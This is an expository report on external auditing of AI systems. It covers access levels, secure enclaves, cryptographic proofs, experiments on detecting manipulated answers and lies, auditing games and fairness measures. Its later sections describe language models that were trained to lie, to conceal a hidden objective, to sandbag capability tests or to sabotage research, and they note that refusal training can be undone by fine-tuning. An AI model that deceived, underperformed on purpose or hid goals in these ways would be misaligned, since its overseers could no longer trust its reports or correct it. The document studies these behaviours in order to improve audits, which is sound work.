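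A model's architecture describes what information goes in, what comes out and how the parts connect, but does not include the weights. An auditor could use it to check a company's claim that its hiring tool never receives an applicant's age. When Twitter published the architecture of its recommendation system, readers learned that half the posts in a user's feed came from accounts the user followed. They could not work out which posts the system would pick, because that depends on the weights. An architecture usually reveals less than a training procedure does, but Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues warn in *Auditing AI* that publishing it could hurt small companies, because larger rivals can easily afford to imitate their models.

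### The trained model

Access to the trained model avoids the problem of multiplicity, because the auditor tests the particular model that people will use. The weakest form is black-box access, which Cen and colleagues compare to crash-testing a car without inspecting its components. The auditor can test the system on invented cases and reuse the tests after the developer redesigns the model.

Black-box access can include more than the public product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists versions of the model saved during training, a version without safety training, the model's written reasoning and a way to switch the safety filters on or off. These help an auditor tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. For example, a chatbot that won't explain how to break into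 a computer network may not know how, or it may have learned to decline during safety training.

An auditor with only black-box access cannot learn why the developer made the system as it is, or how the system would respond to inputs nobody tried. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used even this ordinary query access to extract training data and build copies of advanced models. Cen and colleagues suggest that a cap on queries might be appropriate, but a cap also limits how rare a failure the auditor can rule out.

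Access to output probabilities can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who can only read the answers will probably see nothing wrong in 1,000 tries, whereas one who can read the probabilities will see the answer's 0.01% probability on the first. This works less well for long answers, because a model can express the same harmful advice in countless ways. Outsiders can also use the probabilities to work out a model's size and details of its architecture.

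With white-box access, the auditor can see the model's weights and intermediate values, which can help her search for failures more efficiently. She calculates how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, then makes the changes that move the output closer to a failure. She can also alter the intermediate values directly. This may reveal weaknesses that are hard to find with typed inputs, although some of them may not be ones a user could trigger by typing.

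Auditors can also look for what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can only compare conversations with conservative and liberal users, while a white-box auditor can train a small program to guess a user's politics from the model's intermediate values. If the program can't do it, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics, provided the program was good enough to find the information if it was there. Goyal and colleagues mention an experiment in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only query access did not.

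An auditor who has the weights may still not understand how the model works. The thorough explanations that Casper and colleagues cite are of networks performing simple tasks. White-box access also carries the greatest security risk, since anyone who copies the weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards.

An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can continue its training on examples she chooses. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this often suppresses an ability without removing it, and a small number of new examples can bring it back. Fine-tuning can therefore show what someone could turn the model into, which matters most if customers can fine-tune it themselves or if the weights are public or could be stolen. It doesn't show what ordinary users will encounter. If fine-tuning doesn't bring out an ability, a better method still might. Fine-tuning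 can also leave a dangerous version of the model and a record of how to make one.

Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as "grey-box" access, between black-box and white-box, while Casper and colleagues say it requires at least the equivalent of white-box access. An audit report should therefore state what the auditor could do instead of relying on these labels.

### Company records and user records

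Internal documents and interviews can show what the company knew, when it knew it and whether it followed its own procedures. Model access cannot reveal any of this. This evidence matters because, as Cen and Alur note, much of US law considers intent when deciding who is culpable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and see records of governance and of how the company allocates its computing power. Documents also help auditors choose tests. If the people who rated a chatbot's answers during training all came from one country, the auditor knows to look for biases those raters might share.

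Documents are limited as evidence because the company writes them. A safety report may describe a filter that works poorly or that staff have since changed. Other disclosures give even less detail. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An attestation exposes almost no sensitive information, but METR could not check it without seeing those results. Full test transcripts would be much better evidence, but they might describe hazardous methods and explain how to get past the safeguards.

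Deployment logs are the most direct evidence of how often something happens in real use. A hiring tool's logs show whom it selected. A medical chatbot's logs show which drugs people ask about, in which languages, and what answers they get. But the auditor cannot tell from the logs whether a user acted on a wrong answer, or how the system would handle a request nobody has made. Logs also reveal more private information about users than any other kind of evidence does, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, finances and relationships. In the European Union, regulators who handle such data must keep to what is necessary and proportionate.

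### Whether black-box access is enough

Researchers disagree about how much of this an auditor needs. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Their main reason is multiplicity, which means that the same data or architecture can produce different systems. An auditor can therefore attribute query results to the system itself, but not conclusions drawn from its data or architecture. They add that black-box tests reveal relatively little to outsiders and are easy to repeat. Testing a human hiring panel this way would take a long time, and its members could misreport how they would normally decide. Cen and Alur expect software to behave for the auditor as it does in practice. This seems too optimistic, because a developer could give the auditor different answers, and Cen has since worked with Goyal on how to detect that.

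Earlier in 2024, Casper and colleagues had argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Testers can't try every input, so they rely on hunches about which ones matter and can miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. They can't examine parts of the system separately, so a filter may conceal how readily the model underneath produces harmful answers. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. Asking a language model to explain its decisions does little to help, since its explanations tend not to match how it made those decisions.

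Casper and colleagues also point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box methods. The attackers used the weights of a different, openly available model to find inputs that also worked on the closed models. White-box methods are evidently powerful, but an auditor can sometimes benefit from them without seeing the weights of the model under audit.

The two positions are closer than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. Black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient, and Cen and Alur say that it is not enough for some audits. They agree that it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions, and they cite Casper and colleagues on how deeper access can help to explain a fault. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. The clearest difference in emphasis is in *Auditing AI*, where Cen and colleagues wrote that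 black-box access is "more than enough" in many cases.

Whether black-box access is enough depends on the audit objective. Local Law 144, for example, is about selection rates, and Cen and Alur doubt that its auditors need deeper access if they know what the applicant pool looks like. As Casper and colleagues warn, a system can pass simple statistical tests and still reason in a biased way, but this would breach a requirement about reasoning, not one about selection rates.

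Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument when an audit is meant to show that something, such as a backdoor or a dangerous ability, is absent. No number of harmless answers can prove absence. With deeper access, finding nothing would be stronger evidence, though still not proof.

They also differ over the risk of leaks. Cen and Alur worry that broad access could make a company lose its competitive advantage or help attackers. Casper and colleagues think safeguards can reduce the risk to about the level companies already accept from their own staff. Developers regularly recruit from one another, so employees may carry more know-how to competitors than auditors would. This argument is persuasive for know-how but less so for weights, since anyone who stole them once would have the entire model.

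### Three levels of external access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues try to define it for tests of dangerous capabilities. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

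| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Output probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Methods of internal tests, configuration of tools | At least 20 | Large jumps in capability |
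| AL3 | Intermediate values and gradients, unrestricted choice of fine-tuning objective | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 | Release decisions that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Calling AL1 best practice is generous to the industry. The outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, too little to meet even AL1. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies to provide.

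They also argue that one kind of access cannot replace another. An evaluator with the full dataset would still struggle to find a backdoor without white-box access, and one with the weights but only a few days would have little time to use them. They accept that one kind of access can partly compensate for another, because output probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer samples when time is short. Goyal and colleagues have measured some of these trade-offs.

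The levels suit the purpose for which Charnock and colleagues designed them, but other auditors should be careful about borrowing them, because none of the three includes deployment logs or interviews with staff. An auditor with AL3 access might establish that a model can help with a cyberattack without learning how often people use it for one.

### Examining confidential evidence

Auditors also have information to protect, such as their test questions. If a developer sees the questions in advance, it can train the model on them and make the score meaningless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls protecting both sides' confidential information "mutual privacy".

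The simplest way to protect a company's sensitive material is to examine it on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarize material too sensitive even for that, but the auditor would have to trust the summary. On-site review takes travel and staff time, and it doesn't protect the auditor's test questions if she runs them on the company's machines. The company may also set restrictive terms, as OpenAI did for a six-day outside investigation of a security breach, according to Goyal and colleagues.

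Remote access can achieve something similar. The auditor submits an analysis, which she might first develop on a mock model. The company's servers run it on the real weights, and she receives only the results. Some innocent-looking results would let her reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues propose a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

A secure enclave can protect both the company's model and the auditor's tests. It is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a record of the software loaded in the enclave. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system in which the company and the auditor first check this record, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and releases only the overall result, with a signed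 statement that ties the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the tests. A user could later check that an answer came from the audited model.

Their prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors, because the enclave could not use the graphics chips that normally run such models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip. By their own prices, however, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip, and 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the graphics chip. They expected newer chips to bring the overhead down to as little as five times. They also had to compress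 the model to fit it into memory, and it then scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version.

Enclaves on graphics chips have since become usable. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AVERI, an auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model with unpublished questions. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this as the first such test of a proprietary model near the frontier. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software for both.

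Everyone must trust the maker of the secure hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips. In the Gemini tests, the enclaves were in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to keep Google out of them.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The company first publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment, which it cannot later match to different weights. It then runs the auditor's test and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it did the calculation correctly on the committed weights. The proof does not reveal the weights, and anyone can check it within seconds.

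Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended this to training, so that a company can also prove that its weights came from a particular hidden dataset. They priced several audits of small models:

- **Censorship.** Checking whether a film recommender had pushed a title down its rankings cost $0.42 when they estimated the title's position to within 5 percentage points, and $10.59 to within 1 point. Five times the precision took 25 times as many samples.
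- **Copyright or demographics.** Checking a set of 1,020 training images cost $108.
- **Counterfactual.** Finding out how the recommender would have behaved with different training data or settings cost $8,456, because they had to prove the training twice.

The method reveals the model's architecture. It also can't detect poisoned data, meaning examples that someone has tampered with, because it proves only that the company trained on the dataset it committed to.

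Proofs for large language models take much longer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that it takes close to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed one input of 2,048 tokens. At that speed, an audit with 3,000 such inputs would occupy one graphics chip for about a month. The fastest system they list, Attestable, handles 53 tokens a second on a model with 31 billion weights, according to its vendor. At that rate, the same audit would take about 32 hours. Xia and colleagues caution that such figures come from different hardware and security settings. Training is even harder to prove, because proving one fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it.

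*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out the training. The auditor chooses a measure, the company commits to its weights, and the auditor then reveals the test inputs, so the company can't adjust the model to suit them. The measure could be the difference in a model's errors between two groups, or a sign that the model has memorised a particular document. Proofs for inputs of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the main operations, so a complete proof would take longer. An auditor who accepts such a proof knows the committed model's score on her test, but not how the company trained the model or whether it is the one customers use.

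### The least input for each objective

The table lists the least input that could support a finding on each objective, provided the auditor has good reason to think the input is genuine. More input may make the audit cheaper or the finding better supported.

| Audit objective | Least input | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The company had permission to use its training data | The data and records of where it came from | How the system behaves |
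| A feed's objective rewards posts that anger people | The training objective | Whether users saw more such posts |
| A hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates | Past decisions with applicants' sex, or black-box access and a representative set of applications | Why any gap exists |
| A chatbot can give a dangerous answer | Black-box access | How often it does so in real use |
| Dangerous answers are rarer than a stated rate in real use | Deployment logs, or black-box access and a representative sample of real requests | Whether new kinds of request would cause more |
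| The model is safe without its filters | Black-box access with the filters off | Whether fine-tuning would make it dangerous |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability that others could revive | Permission to fine-tune, and time to use it | Whether a better method would succeed |
| The model has no backdoor or hidden objective | White-box access | Whether the auditor's tools would have found one |
| The company followed its own safety policy | Internal documents and interviews | Whether the policy works |
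| A stated model got a stated score on a stated test | A signed enclave record or a cryptographic proof | Whether the test measures the right thing |

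## How access, data and computing power trade off in experiments

An auditor who has the minimum input her objective requires may want a more reliable finding, and must decide whether to ask for deeper access, more queries or more computing power. The company may refuse one and offer another. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how far the three can replace one another. They trained simulated auditors with different combinations of inputs and compared them on three tasks: estimating a fairness gap, detecting manipulated answers and detecting lies.

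### How the experiments work

Each simulated auditor is a small neural network called a probe. It receives whatever an auditor with a given level of access could get from the audited model and produces a finding, such as an estimate of the gap. Goyal and colleagues train the probe on cases with known answers and test it on new ones.

The experiments vary three quantities: access, data and computing power. Access starts with only the model's final output and adds one deeper level at a time, as far as the first hidden layer. Data is the number of queries, each with its response. Computing power is the number of adjustable weights in the probe. The experiments train a probe 64 times for every combination, with different random draws, to limit the effect of chance on the comparison.

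They then draw curves through combinations that give equal audit quality. Suppose an auditor can estimate a fairness gap to within 5 percentage points using either 100 queries with access to predictions alone or 50 queries with access to the hidden layers. The two combinations lie on the same curve, so a company that won't reveal its hidden layers could allow 50 more queries instead. If deeper access leaves the quality unchanged, the auditor gains nothing by bargaining for it. Only researchers who have full access and know the right answers can draw these curves, but auditors and regulators could use them to decide what to request.

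### Fairness gaps

For this task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. Each classifier took five numbers about an invented person, one of which gave the person's group, and predicted yes or no. The fairness gap was the difference between the two groups' rates of yes predictions. To get a wide range of gaps, the researchers rewarded a large gap when training some classifiers and penalised it when training others.

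Each probe had between 500 and 200,000 weights and received 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries, half from each group, with the classifier's responses. The researchers trained the probes on 1,155 classifiers and tested them on 253 others by measuring the average distance between the estimated and true gaps.

More queries reduced this error by 4 to 10 percentage points for probes with at least 10,000 weights. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, and by very little when a large probe already had 100 queries.

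Access made little difference because a fairness gap is defined on outputs. For an auditor who already sees the outputs, the main problem is that she may have drawn an unusual sample of people, and looking at hidden layers does not make the sample larger. If half of each group gets a yes, the standard error of the measured gap is 50 percentage points with two people per group and 10 points with 50 people per group.

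The benefit of a larger probe is less relevant to real audits. A human auditor would subtract one rate from the other, which takes almost no computing power, whereas the probe had to learn from examples how to estimate the gap from the responses. Its input also grew quickly with the number of queries, because the researchers included the distance between every pair of cases. With 100 queries, the input contained 5,450 numbers, and a probe with about 10,000 weights could have only two units in each layer. Part of the measured benefit of computing power therefore came from making the probe large enough to process its input.

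Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, also found that outputs were enough for this kind of question. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit small networks that predicted death after a brain haemorrhage. They had trained one network on simulated records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated the risk for that group. Astra found the group in all six runs in which it could run code, three with the network's weights and three with only its predictions. With the weights but no ability to run code, it found the group in at most two of three runs. Six runs are too few to rule out a small benefit from the weights, but being able to run code clearly mattered more.

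In a follow-up on real stroke patients, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using queries alone. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed. Most of these failures described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, although its writers knew what kinds of flaw to expect.

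### Manipulated answers

Queries are useful only if the developer answers them honestly. A developer might receive a woman's job application from the auditor, run a similar man's application through the model instead, and report that result. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 more small classifiers. For each query, the dishonest developer substituted a similar case that the classifier placed in the opposite class with about the same confidence. The probe received the query and the reported response, and had to judge whether the classifier had really given that response to that query.

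The score for this task is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe gives two manipulated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The manipulated answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

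The auditor's error rates depend on the score at which she chooses to report manipulation, so an AUROC is not itself an error rate. In this example, with a cutoff of 0.5, she would catch one of the two manipulated answers and wrongly flag one of the two honest ones. With a cutoff of 0.3, she would catch both manipulated answers and still wrongly flag one honest one.

With access to predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, adding access to the raw score raised it by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier. Increasing the probe's size rarely helped beyond the smallest probes.

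Many different applications could produce a "yes", so the answer alone doesn't show which one did. To detect a substitution from predictions alone, the probe would have to learn how each classifier works. The hidden layers contain more detail about the input, especially the first layer, where the classifier has discarded little of it. The probe can therefore detect a mismatch between an answer and its claimed input mainly from the hidden layers.

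The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues tried a simpler substitution, using the nearest case with the opposite prediction regardless of confidence, an auditor could detect it almost perfectly from the raw score alone. These substitutes lay close to the boundary between yes and no, so their raw scores were close to zero.

A more determined developer could also forge the hidden layers' values. In the simulation, the developer always handed over genuine internal values, but for the wrong input. The researchers expect several consistent layers to be harder to fake than a single answer, but they did not test this. A more direct defence would be a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced each response from the auditor's own input.

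### Lies by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of weights). The transcripts came from an existing collection, Liars' Bench. In each one, the model first received a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then a user asked it whether a simple statement was true. For example, when told to deceive, Llama said Bishkek was not a city but a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right.

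The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. It was trained on between 100 and 3,000 transcripts labelled as honest or lying. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe, which had 30,000 weights.

| What the probe receives | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
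| The same plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, so on average thirty times as much data did not make up for the missing layer. The deeper layers added little, unlike in the manipulation task, where the layer nearest the input was useful. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a standard method with no hidden layers of its own, did about as well as the best probes.

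How well more data could replace access to hidden layers varied between models. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.88 and 100 transcripts with one layer scored 0.85, so data could replace access. For Qwen, the same combinations scored 0.88 and 0.98, so the extra transcripts did not fully make up for the missing layer. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

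The comparison also understates what an auditor can do with text. The probe received only a compressed count of the words in each question and reply, not their order. The lies were false answers to simple factual questions, so an auditor with an encyclopedia could have caught most of them from the transcript alone. Access to hidden layers is likely to help more with lies that she can't check against outside facts, such as a model's false claim that it doesn't know something.

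The 3,000 transcripts also covered only about 300 different statements for each model, with several transcripts for each statement. More varied statements might have made data a better substitute for access.

### New kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data. In one set, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer. In another, the model responded to a harmful purpose by picking an answer other than its usual one. In a third, the model described its character as the opposite of what it usually claimed.

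With all the hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. It was about 0.8 for false self-descriptions. For deliberately changed answers, it was 0.74 on Qwen but no better than chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47).

For probes with hidden layers, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028, while the score on familiar lies kept rising. Some combinations of model and lie still improved. Deeper access also had mixed effects. On changed answers, Llama's score was 0.57 with output probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers. Larger probes scored 0.03 higher on new lies on average.

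A likely explanation is that the probes learned to recognise signs of the instruction to deceive, which came with every lie in their training data. The researchers suggest this, and it fits the results on Llama, where the probes' scores fell least on the false self-descriptions, for which the model had sometimes also been instructed to lie. An auditor who wants to detect lies in ordinary use should therefore not rely on a score of 0.99 from a test with instructed lies. She would need examples of the kind of lie she is looking for, and these may not exist yet.

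### How far the trade-offs apply

Each score is a lower bound on what a given combination of access, data and computing power allows, because another method might use the same resources better. The benefits of more data or access are therefore more certain than the apparent limits of having less. The fairness and manipulation results also come from tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the lies come from a benchmark.

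In these experiments, "computing power" covers only the size of the probe, not the computation needed to run the model under audit, which may be much greater. The researchers needed at least two graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each to extract the hidden layers of Llama and Qwen. An auditor who obtained the weights of such models without suitable hardware could do little with them.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. This is sensible because a right to query a model is of little use if the company allows only ten queries. But three tasks are too few to determine how much of each the rules should require. The researchers propose extending the method to training data, documents, deployment logs and the length of the audit.

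### Searching for a planted objective

The simulated auditors had an easier job than most real auditors because they knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors must find it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to conceal this objective when questioned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and the team that could only query the model failed. This suggests that access helps, but only one team had such limited access. Because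 that team lacked both the weights and the data, its failure doesn't show which of them mattered.

People who know the answer can't play the game again, so in July 2025 Anthropic gave it to AI agents, programs that investigate a model without step-by-step human direction. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The extra computing power partly made up for a single agent's tendency to fixate on early ideas. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which make a model's internal values readable, were both key to success. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be inflated.

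*AuditBench* is a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each run, the agent could write 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best method raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text.

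Interpretability tools did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the models with the strongest training against confession they lowered it by almost 4 points. This is consistent with the other experiments, because the planted behaviours appear in a model's answers once someone asks about the right subject, so an auditor may gain more from better questions than from deeper access. The agent also used its tools badly. It left the basic version of plain-text continuation unused in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and misleading output from some tools distracted it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to benefit more from the same tools.

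Auditors did worse in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on capability tests. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models, and could query all five and access their internal values. The team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than random guessing would average.

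Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was enough to fully restore the underperforming models' hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. It was therefore better at removing underperformance than at showing which models had been underperforming. The game involved so few models and only one team of auditors that its results cannot provide a general error rate.

| Game | Auditors and effort | Access | Result |
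|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Three research teams | Queries, weights, sample of training data | All found it |
| Hidden objective | One research team | Queries | Did not find it |
| Hidden objective, replayed | One AI agent | Queries, interpretability tools, training data | Found it in 13% of attempts |
| Hidden objective, replayed | Many AI agents, findings pooled | The same | Found it in 42% of attempts |
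| *AuditBench* | AI agent, 25,000 tokens | Queries | 35.5% of runs succeeded |
| *AuditBench* | AI agent, 25,000 tokens, help from another model | Queries, plain-text continuation | 58.0% of runs succeeded |
| Underperforming models | 3–4 people, 160 person-hours | Queries, internal values | 1 of 5 classified correctly |
| Underperforming models | The same team, 80 more person-hours | The same, plus fine-tuning | 2 of 5 classified correctly |

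Ample data and computing power don't guarantee a finding in other settings either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 people full records of research projects, unlimited computing power and 90 minutes per audit. The participants' AUROC for telling sabotaged projects from honest ones was 0.59.

Success in these games also depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model states its planted bias and how well black-box audits perform. A method that works on models that often mention their flaw may therefore fail on one that rarely does. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw best resembles those that arise by accident, so auditors should test their methods on several kinds before trusting an audit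 that finds nothing.

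## Auditing for bias

An auditor checking for bias usually knows which groups to compare, unlike the auditors in the auditing games, who did not know what flaw to look for. Bias is still hard to audit because the word can refer to several measurable properties, and a system that is fair by one measure is often unfair by another.

### Three measures of fairness

Suppose an employer could find out which applicants would do a job well. An auditor could then check a hiring tool in three ways:

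- **Selection-rate parity.** The tool selects the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates.** Among applicants who would do the job well, the tool wrongly rejects the same share of each group. Among those who would do it badly, it wrongly selects the same share of each group.
- **Equal predictive value.** Among the applicants whom the tool selects, the same share of each group would do the job well.

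The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that COMPAS rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. Both were right about the numbers, but ProPublica was measuring error rates and Northpointe was measuring predictive value.

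Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such a conflict is unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof is one equation that holds for each group:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people the tool rates high-risk who reoffend. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the equation gives them different FPRs.

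In the data that ProPublica published on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A hypothetical tool rates 70% of the reoffenders in each group as high-risk, and 70% of its high-risk ratings in each group are correct. Among 1,000 black defendants, 510 reoffend and the tool rates 357 of them as high-risk. If those 357 are 70% of its high-risk ratings, it must have given 510 such ratings, so it wrongly rated 153 of the 490 non-reoffenders as high-risk. Among 1,000 white defendants, it correctly rates 273 of the 390 reoffenders as high-risk and wrongly gives that rating to 117 of the 610 non-reoffenders.

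| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 51% | 39% |
| Rated high-risk | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffend, among those rated high-risk | 70% | 70% |
| Rated low-risk, among reoffenders | 30% | 30% |
| Rated high-risk, among non-reoffenders | 31% | 19% |

The developer could adjust the tool so that, in each group, it wrongly rates 20% of non-reoffenders as high-risk and still misses 30% of reoffenders. A high-risk rating would then be right 78% of the time for black defendants and 69% of the time for white defendants. Apart from trivial cases, the developer can equalize both the error rates and the reliability of high-risk ratings across groups only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never wrongly rates anyone high-risk.

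Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so the equation cannot determine which measure matters. If a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, there is a strong case for caring about the people wrongly rated high-risk. An auditor should also ask where the base rates come from. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the recorded difference in reoffending reflects a difference in policing.

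Employers rarely learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed, so an auditor can calculate selection rates from ordinary hiring records but not error rates. Chouldechova considers selection-rate parity hard to justify for predictions of reoffending but well suited to employment, where law or policy may call for equal proportions.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an auditor to test a hiring tool for disparate impact, meaning a difference in outcomes between groups, whether or not anyone intended it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the method, which compares the groups' selection rates.

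If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most selected category to get the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, she finds the median score of the whole sample and uses the share of each category that scored above it in place of the selection rate. She repeats the calculation for the sexes, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of the two. In the rule's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives rates of 48% and 47% and an impact ratio of 0.98 for women.

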